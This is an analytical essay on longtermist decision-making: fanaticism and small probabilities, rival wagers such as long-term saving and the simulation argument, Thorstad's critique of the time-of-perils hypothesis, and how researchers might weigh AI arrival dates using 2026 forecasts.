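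Tarsney's approach matches expected value at moderately small probabilities and lets people choose at extremely small ones, which is about what many of them want. But it makes whether the altruist may save a thousand people in front of her depend on how unsure she is about distant galaxies. Someone who finds the example of the ancient Egyptians troubling should find this troubling too. The result also depends on the shape of the uncertainty. If the background follows the ordinary bell curve, whose tails thin out faster, no gamble that might fail can dominate the sure thing, however wide the curve is. With heavier tails, a large enough spread makes fanatical choices compulsory again.

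### One donor or everyone's effort

Greaves and MacAskill think longtermists may not need to settle any of this, because society's chances of affecting the distant future are not tiny. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction this century, and estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting such a catastrophe. People wear a helmet on a 35-mile ride to reduce a risk a tenth that size.

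The table also includes their estimates for two other kinds of work. Each chance is divided by the money spent to find how much of it a $100 gift accounts for.

| Work | Total cost | Chance that it averts a catastrophe | Share of a $100 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10^-12 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 2 × 10^-16 |
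| Tracking large asteroids | $71 million | 1 in 2.8 billion | 5 × 10^-16 |

The asteroid figure is the best supported, but it still depends on a guess that a collision with an asteroid more than 10 km wide would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Their estimate that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on the subject was spending less than $30 million a year on it. As more money goes into the field, the next billion will probably achieve less.

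On the same figures, a single donor who gives $10,000 to AI safety has a far smaller chance of averting a catastrophe, one in ten billion. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, calculate that if the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, a £10,000 donation of this kind does as much good as saving 10,000 lives. To make it, the donor would give up about four lives that the best health charities would be fairly certain to save with the same money.

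Greaves and MacAskill admit that it is hard to find ordinary decisions that depend on such small chances. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, but that may not be why people wear one. They suspect that our intuitions about society's choices are sound but that our intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable, and they cite psychological research on how badly people handle such probabilities. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine longtermism. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Askell and Neth suggest in their chapter of the 2025 volume that longtermists with well-calibrated beliefs are less likely to act fanatically than people might assume.

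The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that someone who ignores small probabilities can still be a longtermist, because she can consider what people achieve together. Under Monton's threshold for ignoring probabilities, a donor could ignore the effect of giving $100 to strengthen health systems, but not the effect of giving $300. A $100 gift towards tracking asteroids would fall right at the threshold. If every donor were deciding whether to give $100 and ignored the effect of her own gift, none would have a reason to contribute to work that has a one in 2.2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Yet they would all think the work worth funding if a government paid for all of it.

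But the donor controls only her own $100, and her choice doesn't affect whether the others give. It is also unclear whom to count. If she may include everyone who ever faces a similar choice, she can bring almost any probability above the threshold, and ignoring small probabilities would no longer rule anything out. The case for counting the group is strongest when its members decide together, as the trustees of a foundation do. It is weaker for donors who share aims and only adjust to one another's giving, though they can still ask what their combined money would achieve before each decides where to give.

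People working together cannot raise their chance of making a difference above the credence that the present is pivotal. Suppose everyone alive joined in, and success was certain if the present was pivotal. With a credence of 0.1%, they would have a one in a thousand chance of saving the future, and a person could think that worth a great deal of money without being a fanatic. With a credence of 10^-18, even their combined chance would be one in a million trillion, which is below Monton's threshold.

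## Rival wagers and stacked assumptions

An altruist who is willing to act on small probabilities may still have good reason to reject the wager. Other unlikely claims with enormous stakes may favour a different action. The claim that the present is pivotal may also depend on several further claims, which would make it much less likely than it first appears.

### The many-gods objection

Critics of Pascal's wager on eternal happiness point out that he considered only one god. Another god might damn everyone who worships Pascal's, or might send believers to hell and sinners to heaven. If enormous stakes are enough to make one of these possibilities count, they make all of them count, and it is no longer clear which way to bet.

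Pascal can't easily defend his wager by saying that his God is more likely than the others. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a god with a credence of 10% and a god with a credence of one in a billion seem to count equally. The altruist's stakes are finite, so the likelihoods matter for her. The earlier grant has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 units of good, which adds 100 units to its expected value. An equal chance of doing 10,000 units of harm would cancel this, but a one-in-a-million chance would subtract only 0.01 units.

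In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, posted on 26 December 2025, Thorstad turns the objection against the time of perils hypothesis. He says that people can always invent more high-stakes claims about the future, and he offers two. In one, somebody ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols for ever. In the other, a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. The right answer is that both claims are wildly implausible, and it would be silly to invent a benevolent dictator with equally large stakes instead. Thorstad would put the chance of the endless carols below 10^-100. He thinks defenders of the time of perils have to argue about plausibility too, and he accuses some of them of making up a probability instead. For example, he asks what supports the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's supposition of a 0.01% chance that the future could hold 10^52 happy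 people. That chance gives 10^48 people in expectation, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would save 10^28 lives.

Chappell, his other main target, replied under the post that he had already made an exception for opposite stakes that cancel out, and that he found the carols far less credible than the time of perils. He said that he had used a credence of 1% only as an illustration, and that his point was that showing a hypothesis to be probably false does not show that the stakes are low. Thorstad answered that everyone worth talking to already understands this and that the real disagreement is about the probabilities. Thorstad is right about where the disagreement lies for the altruist, since Chappell's point doesn't give her a probability to put in the formula.

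Another commenter, TFD, added that many moderately bad possibilities can together cancel one very good one. With pandemic research, the most obvious source of such possibilities is survival, because preventing extinction makes every long future more likely, including those full of suffering. If good futures are three times as likely as equally bad ones, A is half what it would be if every future were good, so a break-even credence of 0.1% would rise to 0.2%. If good and bad futures are equally likely, A is zero.

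Some people think the balance is worse than that. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who prioritises reducing suffering over creating happiness. He writes that he would probably prefer people not to colonise space. An altruist who shares his values may accept every step of the wager and still see no reason to fund work whose main benefit is a larger future.

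### Is a lasting fall in risk an arbitrary guess?

The best reply to Thorstad's comparison came from David Mathers, who was far from sure that Thorstad was wrong about the time of perils. Mathers thought the carols were a poor analogy, partly because they are so specific, while risk could be high for a while and then low in a great many ways. He compared the time of perils to predicting that there will be cars on Mars in 2120, and the carols to predicting that there will be a humanoid robot there that stacks crates and is nicknamed Carol. Longtermists have also argued that the present risk is high, whereas nobody has argued for the carols.

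His main point was that people generally don't want humanity to die out, and this could well remain true for millions of years. Many people will therefore be trying to bring about a lasting fall in risk, while hardly anyone will be aiming for an eternity of carols.

This is a good reason to take the hypothesis more seriously than an arbitrary guess, but it doesn't make it likely. People already want to survive, yet if the hypothesis is true, the risk is high now. In an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers whether greater unity among nations would help. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a government that represents 5% of humanity, so he reckons that unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. The strongest versions of the hypothesis need the risk to fall by a factor of thousands. His calculation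 isn't decisive, because a little more concern could lower the risk a great deal if the necessary measures were cheap. But anyone who relies on the wish to survive has to explain why it will lower the risk so much more in the future than it does now.

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the default probability for a strong claim about the distant future is tiny, because competing claims can't be true together. If there are a million of them, their average probability is at most one in a million. Chappell objects that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are strong. He thinks Thorstad is himself far too confident that nobody will settle other star systems in the next two thousand years. In his view, neither side may treat its starting point as justified by default and demand that the other do all the arguing.

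Chappell seems right that both sides have to argue for their probabilities. Thorstad wrote in the discussion that if he ended a paper by giving the time of perils a probability of 10^-100, readers would rightly object that he hadn't supported the figure. An altruist with no settled view can't adopt 1% just because it sounds modest, but 10^-15 isn't a neutral choice either. Mathers said he would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's credence was below about one in 10,000.

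### A wager in favour of saving

Some rivals to the wager are much more plausible than the carols. One is to save money for a very long time. MacAskill warns donors against ruling out that their money could last more than a thousand years. A fund that did last might end up with a significant fraction of the world's wealth, so saving could have very great expected value even if the probability of success is very low. This is the same reasoning as the wager, but it favours saving.

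Its effect depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, an altruist has a 1% credence that the present is pivotal, and her expected loss is 10 units if she waits and 0.99 if she acts urgently. Suppose these figures ignore everything after the next thousand years, and that her savings have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a very distant hinge. If they would do 5,000 units of good there, the expected loss from acting urgently rises by 5 units. This weakens the wager, but she should still act urgently. At about 9,000 units, the two expected losses are equal. At 20,000, saving has the lower expected loss, so she should save.

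No fund can outgrow the world economy for ever, so her fund's share of the world's wealth is a better guide than its value in pounds. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point a year, a fund that lasts 1,000 years will increase its share about 21,000-fold.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected share, compared with today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 150 | 140 times as large |
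| 2% | 1 in 600 million | 1/28,000 as large |

At the lower rate, this rival could easily outweigh the wager. At the higher rate, it makes almost no difference unless a pound would do vastly more good at the distant hinge than now. The evidence on how long funds last is too poor to say which rate is closer. Over a thousand years, courts and governments would also have many opportunities to interfere. Diminishing returns count against the rival too, since the last pound of a fund that already owned a tenth of the world would do much less good than its first.

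The saver also needs humanity to survive. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century, there would be only an 11% chance that anyone was left after a thousand years to spend the money. Someone who saves for the very distant future relies on others to work on survival in the meantime. Still, a defender of the wager can't dismiss this rival as far-fetched, because both depend on a long future in which a little money can make a great difference.

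### If we live in a simulation

The other serious rival wager favours helping people who are alive now. Future civilisations might run millions of detailed simulations of the twenty-first century, and the people in them would believe they were living in it. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if simulated people greatly outnumber the rest, we are probably simulated. Riley Harris points out in a summary of Teruji Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* that the argument can be no stronger than our belief that so many simulated people exist.

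In 2019, MacAskill used the idea that we might live in a simulation against the hinge hypothesis. Our descendants would probably be most interested in simulating the most influential period, just as historians study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. If we seem to be living in that period, this is some evidence that we are in a simulation. Reducing existential risk would then matter much less, because the simulated world would probably end soon whatever we did, and if it lasted longer, the simulators might run fewer others afterwards. MacAskill did not put much weight on the argument, and thought it more likely that the arguments for the hinge hypothesis are weak than that we live in a simulation.

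The possibility of a simulation may make no difference to the choice between acting urgently and saving. Suppose the altruist initially gives a 1% chance that the present is pivotal and a 99% chance that it is not. She then comes to believe there is a 90% chance that she is in a simulation that will soon end. Her credence that she is in the real world at a pivotal time falls to 0.1%, and her credence that she is in the real world at an ordinary time falls to 9.9%. The ratio is still 1 to 99, so the wager is as good compared with saving as it was before. If anything, she has a new reason to spend, because she will never use her savings if the world is about to end.

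The simulation argument does more to strengthen the case for helping people now. Suppose there is one real Earth and a million simulated ones, and each simulation stops within a century. An altruist on the real Earth has copies on the simulated ones who face the same choice with the same information, so they do whatever she does. If she helps people now, people benefit on a million and one Earths, while work on the distant future matters only on the real one. Tomasik thinks she should count the effects of her copies' choices as well as her own. He expects most simulations to be short, because the computing power for one long simulation could run many short ones.

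A larger future doesn't restore the advantage of long-term work. A civilisation with ten times the computing power can help or harm ten times as many beings, but if it spends the same fraction of that power on simulating times like ours, it also runs ten times as many of those simulations. The two effects cancel. In Tomasik's formula, the advantage of long-term work over helping now is approximately

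T × D / F,

where T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the future, D is how reliably we can do so compared with influencing the present, and F is the fraction of future computing spent on simulating planets at our stage. His rough guesses are 10,000 for T, one in 1,000 for D and one in a million for F. Long-term work then comes out about 10 million times as good as helping now.

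Ten million to one still favours the distant future, as Tomasik says. Without simulations, if the beings alive now account for only 10^-30 of all the experience still to come, the same values of T and D would make the advantage about 10^31 to one. On his estimates, simulations therefore weaken the case for long-term work enormously without overturning it. Other guesses would reverse the result. If future experience mattered no more than ours and our influence on it were a millionth as reliable, the two kinds of work would be equally good. If our influence were any less reliable than that, helping now would be better.

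The argument doesn't require much confidence in simulations. If there were a 1% chance that they are as common as Tomasik guesses, the advantage of long-term work would be about a billion to one. With a 0.01% chance, it would be about 100 billion to one. The argument is in effect a wager for helping now, since even a low credence that our choices have vast numbers of copies greatly reduces the advantage of long-term work.

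One reply, which Tomasik attributes to Michael Vassar, is that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution. If he is Napoleon, his actions matter a great deal. Similarly, the altruist could plan for the case in which she is not simulated. This reply works well if only her own effects count. With a 10% chance of being on the real Earth, she keeps a tenth of the value of her long-term work, which is a minor loss when the stakes are astronomical. But if she is choosing for all her copies, the reply is weak, because the number of people they could help is astronomical too. The force of the simulation argument therefore depends heavily on whether she should count what her copies do, and people who study decision-making disagree about that.

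### Assumptions that must all be true

The credence in the wager may also be lower than it looks. Thorstad finds four claims inside the versions of the time of perils that give the highest values to reducing risk:

1. Existential risk is startlingly high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
2. It will drop quickly and dramatically within a few centuries.
3. The risk per century will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
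4. It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

The highest estimates also assume that population and welfare will grow enormously and that bad outcomes are fairly unlikely. Counted as one claim, these assumptions bring the total to five. If the five claims are independent and each has a probability of 10%, the chance that all are true is one in 100,000, so a missed hinge would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting. It is easy to overestimate the combined probability because none of the claims sounds absurd at 10%. At 50% each, the combined probability would be one in 32, and at 90% it would be 59%.

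These claims are almost certainly not independent. To find the chance that they are all true, we multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. Suppose the first claim is 10% likely and each of the other four is 50% likely if those before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then about one in 160, roughly 600 times as high as before. If the other four were certain to be true whenever the first was, the chance would be 10%.

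Some of Thorstad's claims seem to support each other. A fall in risk by a factor of 10,000 is a dramatic drop, so the third claim adds little to the second except a number. Any institution able to make people that safe would also have a better chance than today's governments of keeping them safe. Other connections weaken the defender's case. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad observes that people usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so their reason for accepting the first claim is also a reason to doubt the second.

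An altruist doesn't need the strongest version of the hypothesis. Suppose it has a probability of one in 100,000 and would make her grant worth a million units, which adds 10 units to the expected value. A weaker version, with a smaller drop in risk and a shorter future, might have a probability of 1% and make the grant worth 5,000 units, which adds 50. She should add up the contributions from all the versions and from other ways the present might be pivotal, such as value lock-in. Thorstad's multiplication is a good argument against pairing the strongest version's stakes with a weaker version's probability.

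### If the risk stays high

A model from *High risk, low reward* shows most clearly how much depends on the drop in risk. In the model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and the risk of extinction this century is 20%. An altruist can cut that risk by a tenth, to 18%.

If the risk returns to 20% in every later century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected total of about five centuries, including this one. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is therefore worth 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. If instead the risk is 20% next century and then falls to 0.01% per century, surviving this century is worth about 8,000v, because humanity would have an 80% chance of reaching a safe period with an expected length of about 10,000 centuries. The same two-point increase is then worth 160v, or 1,600 times as much.

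Even a low credence in the safer future can make the action much more valuable. If the altruist thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall in this way and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%, the action is worth about 1.7v, seventeen times as much as if she were certain that the risk would stay high. At a credence of one in 1,600, the two possibilities contribute equally to the action's value. At one in 100,000, the chance of a safer future adds less than 2% to that value. On this model, the dispute between Thorstad and Chappell matters a great deal for credences between about 0.01% and 1%, and much less below that.

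Persistent risk also weakens the case for saving money to use later, because it lowers both the chance that anyone will be there to use it and the value of the future they could still protect. Thorstad concludes that consequentialists may do better to spend their resources on people alive now.

### Repeating the wager

A person who has accepted one low credence because of the stakes may do the same with the next difficulty. Thorstad thinks this might work once, depending on the numbers, but that repeating it greatly reduces the plan's expected value. If the altruist relies on several independent claims and gives each a credence of 1%, each one divides the expected value of her plan by 100. Starting from Tomasik's advantage of 10 million to one, three such claims would leave long-term work ten times as good as helping now, and a fourth would make it ten times worse. With eight, even everyone's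 combined effort would have at most a 10^-16 chance of success, which is below Monton's threshold for ignoring probabilities.

The altruist's case can rest on even fewer such claims if she has other duties. Suppose she has promised the money to someone else. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to do what is best for the long-term future when the stakes are very high and the competing duties are not too serious. To use this argument, she has to show that her long-term project is much better than keeping the promise, so her estimate of the project's value can fall by fewer orders of magnitude before the argument fails.

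Three days after the calculation with 10^52 people, Bentham's Bulldog also applied the reasoning to fanaticism. He argued that anyone unsure whether fanaticism is right should mostly act like a fanatic, because fanatical considerations then dominate. Suppose the altruist thinks there is a 10% chance that fanaticism is true. If it is, a tiny chance of a vast future can be far better than any ordinary good deed, and if it isn't, she loses only the ordinary good deed, so she should apparently take the gamble.

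She can resist this argument in several ways. It treats a choice between theories as a gamble and then follows expected value without limit, which people who reject fanaticism refuse to do. It also needs a common scale for comparing what is at stake on different theories, and someone who thinks value has an upper limit may not accept the fanatic's scale. She could also raise the many-gods objection by giving some credence to a theory on which abandoning people in need for a tiny chance is an enormous wrong. She would then have to compare the two theories on their merits. The case for fanaticism is also disputed. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines one argument from Beckstead and Thomas and one from Wilkinson, and finds neither persuasive. This doesn't show that fanaticism is false, but it is a reason to look at the arguments before assigning it a credence of 10%.

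Repeated wagers can also distort the choice of a plan. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against plans that assume several convenient, improbable things at once. He was writing about people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and plan only for the case in which a particular miracle occurs, because "we're all dead anyways if not". He accepted that good surprises sometimes happen, but argued that a specific surprise chosen in advance is much less likely than some good surprise occurring. He added that people who have stopped thinking about the real situation will be badly placed to use any luck they get.

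Suppose a researcher plans only for a world in which the danger is twenty years away, governments cooperate, and her favourite technique works. If each of these assumptions independently has a 10% chance of being true, she is planning for one world in a thousand. A plan that does 1,000 units of good there and nothing elsewhere has an expected value of 1. A less ambitious plan that does 10 units in 30% of all worlds has an expected value of 3. She would be right to ignore the other 999 worlds only if nothing she could do would make a difference in them.

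## Which AI arrival dates to plan for

Many people who work on AI risk use a version of the wager when they choose projects. Their AI timelines, meaning the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for AI of some specified, very high capability, often span several decades. Some plan for arrival within a few years even though they think a later date is more likely, because they expect their work to matter most if AI comes early.

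### Multiplying probability by usefulness

Suppose a researcher divides the future into three periods. For each period, she estimates how likely AI is to arrive then and how much good another month of her work today would do if AI did arrive then. She multiplies the two numbers and prioritizes the period with the largest product. In the table, she can choose among three projects, each of which helps only if AI arrives in its intended period.

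| AI arrives | Probability | Usefulness | Product | Product if she is still a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| In 5 to 20 years | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Later | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The least likely period gets the largest weight. But if she is a student who could contribute little within five years, her usefulness in the early period might be 2 instead of 10. The early period then gets the smallest weight, although the probabilities are unchanged. With only two periods, this is the break-even calculation again, with the two estimates of usefulness in place of the two losses.

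Most real projects would help in more than one period, so she should add up the products for each project. A method for detecting deception by AI systems might do 6 units of good if AI arrives early, 3 in the middle period and 1 later. Its expected value is 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 3 units, more than any of the three specialised projects. Delaney agrees in *What timelines to act on* that people should, in theory, weigh every date this way. As a rough shortcut, he suggests planning for the date by which you think AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the researcher spreads her 50% evenly over the middle period, that date is about eight years away.

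*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares preparing for AI that arrives by about 2035 with preparing for AI that arrives in the following fifty years. In its first model, the usefulness of work depends mainly on how much other people will have done by the time AI arrives. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so a month of work is worth a tenth as much if the total is ten times as large. The median guesses of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as well suited to early arrival as to late arrival, and that preparations for late arrival would eventually receive ten times as much work. By these estimates, preparing for early arrival is about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

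His second model reverses the ranking. It assumes that work attracts more work, so anything that makes a field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger when AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done, and the median guess was that they had done three times as much for late arrival as for early arrival. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes preparing for late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable.

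The guesses also varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with all the lowest answers and about 150 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of preparation were worth taking seriously, and that people might be doing too little for early arrival. Many forecasters now expect AI to arrive within what he called the early period.

### Reasons to favour early or late dates

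If AI arrives in three years, nearly everyone who will ever prepare for it is already doing so, and each person's work is a large part of the total effort. If it arrives in thirty years, governments and thousands of other researchers will probably have joined them.

People also have no later chance to prepare for an early date. Suppose a team of ten will work until AI arrives, and it is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or 20. If they split the first decade evenly between the two dates, the early date gets 50 person-years of work and the late one gets 150, because the whole second decade goes to it. To give each date 100 person-years, they have to spend the entire first decade on the early one. Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from preparing for an early arrival to preparing for a late one than the reverse.

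Early arrival is also easier to picture, since it would probably involve today's companies and methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for considerations of this kind in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. One answer was that some people concerned about safety already work at the companies that would build AI if it came soon, while a government or a less sympathetic company might build it later. Another was that a world war or a collapse in public reasoning could leave people unable to steer events by the time AI arrives, which counts against late dates as a discount rate does.

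The main reason to plan for later dates is that some valuable work is slow. In an essay on when to do work that reduces existential risk, which Cotton-Barratt builds on, Ord notes that people see a problem more clearly when it is close, which favours leaving detailed work until later. But choosing a direction, improving one's skills and recruiting others are most valuable early, because everything done afterwards benefits. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord recommended spending more of the next decade on direction, skills and growth. That decade is now over, but his reasoning still holds for anyone who thinks AI is at least ten years away.

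In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord calculates how much value a slow project loses from the chance that AI arrives first. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, including planning, writing and publishing, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. A book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. It is still the better choice if, without the deadline, it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the quickest alternative. If the chance of being too late were 50%, it would have to do twice as much good.

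Other projects can easily exceed this threshold. Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord adds that work on AI risk is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the deadline. If neglect makes immediate work three times as valuable, the book has to be 3.75 times as good as the alternative would be without that advantage. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

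The fear of looking foolish can distort this choice in either direction. Cotton-Barratt suspected that it puts people off preparing for early arrival, since the effort will usually seem pointless in hindsight. In an interview summarised in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord worries about people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made the work obsolete. In both cases, trying to avoid regret can lead people away from the plan with the highest expected value.

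### Whether early arrival gives more leverage

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor question the common view that people can do the most good if AI arrives very soon. They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens, which is what the usefulness column in the researcher's table shows.

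They point out that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one, so they multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of that future. To estimate that value, each of them guessed the chance that humanity would avoid each of four other failures: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, leaders with poor values, and mistakes in how people reflect on or combine their values. Multiplying the four chances gives the figures below, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future.

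| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four guesses for 2045 in fact multiply to 0.16.) Both think the future is worth most in the 2035 scenario. A very fast transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045, China is much more likely to lead, which they expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. On their figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

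According to Forethought, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. If AI arrives soon, takeover risk is probably higher, so there is more of it to reduce, and fewer people will be working on it. MacAskill and Taylor reach a different conclusion about money, which is harder to spend well in a hurry, and about work meant to improve a future without an AI takeover. That work is wasted if AI does take over, so they favour planning for dates more than ten years away, when they expect humanity to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover.

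They put little trust in the exact numbers, and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. A factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is also small compared with the other differences between people's situations. The researcher's usefulness in the early period fell by a factor of five when she became a student, and guesses about how much more work late arrival would attract ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. So the value of the future will decide the question only for someone already close to indifferent.

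How neglected each date is depends on how much other people are preparing for it, which nobody seems to have measured. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already specialise in AI risk prepare for it heavily and may even be betting on it. If he is right, a civil servant has good reason to raise the possibility of arrival in 2028, while a new safety researcher might do more good with a ten-year project. Ord recommends that the community cover every plausible date while individuals specialise, so the student and the experienced policymaker can plan for different dates even if they agree on how likely each date is.

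The date people should plan for also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Delaney notes that someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, and so should prepare for early arrival. Someone who thinks a catastrophe almost certain may see hope only if AI arrives late, and so should plan for late arrival. This second argument can turn into the planning Yudkowsky warned against, where people assume whatever would make success possible.

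### Forecasts made in 2026

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article comparing forecasts, explains that the survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile across non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The panel's median probability of arrival by 2100 was 80%, so the implied chance of arrival by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

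The AI Futures Project began with a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland moved his own median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

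The group's newest forecast is much earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The group published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted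 that these would change the main conclusion.

Leaders of Google DeepMind also now expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article also reports that he admitted using urgent language partly to get the attention of governments and the public. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

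Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038 in March and had not changed by his July interview. His 80% interval runs from about three years away to a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. One of his reasons for doubting early dates is that AI systems keep mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities they need. Another is that recent progress has been fastest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

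The evidence is mixed on whether the early forecasts are too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. He finds that the systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predict. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares earlier predictions with the past eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

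Todd's comparison is a reason to make the expert panel's date earlier, but correctly predicting eighteen months of progress does not show who is right about the next twenty years. Naam's data are more relevant to whether AI can take over research by 2027, because that depends on AI handling long, messy tasks. Todd and Naam could both be right if AI keeps improving quickly but takes years longer to replace human researchers than the AI Futures Project expects.

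A planner also has to choose the milestone that matters for her work. Someone who wants AI companies to monitor the systems they use internally should plan for the date when AI automates research, which could be long before it can do most office jobs. Someone preparing for mass unemployment should pay more attention to the panel's definition. Either planner's deadline may come before the milestone, because laws and company policies take time to change.

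### More like insurance than Pascal's wager

A planner can doubt the early forecasts and still give early arrival a substantial probability. Suppose she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the AI Futures Project's general picture is right. If it is, she puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 50%, and otherwise at 2%. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%, which is more than 100 times the 0.1% chance of fire that the householder in the earlier example insured against.

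Many planners can therefore justify preparing for early arrival without relying on the tiny probabilities that make fanaticism a worry. The chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe may still be tiny, as it was for the individual donor, but the chance that the preparations will be needed is not. A 12% chance of something happening within little more than a year is enough to justify planning for it if it could affect everyone alive, even without assuming an astronomically large future.

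The opposite mistake is to plan only for the most likely date. In March, Ord read off the probabilities in Kokotajlo's forecast at the time of when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They were 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next one, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later still. On that forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-thirds chance of preparing for the wrong one.

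AI could arrive in 2028 without settling the long-term future, so an early arrival wouldn't necessarily make the present pivotal. Ord thinks that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that even a superintelligent system might need six months to twenty years to gain the experience for senior jobs. If he is right, people might have time to notice and correct mistakes. But if a single company or government gained overwhelming power within months, which Forethought considers more likely if AI arrives soon, the result could last indefinitely.

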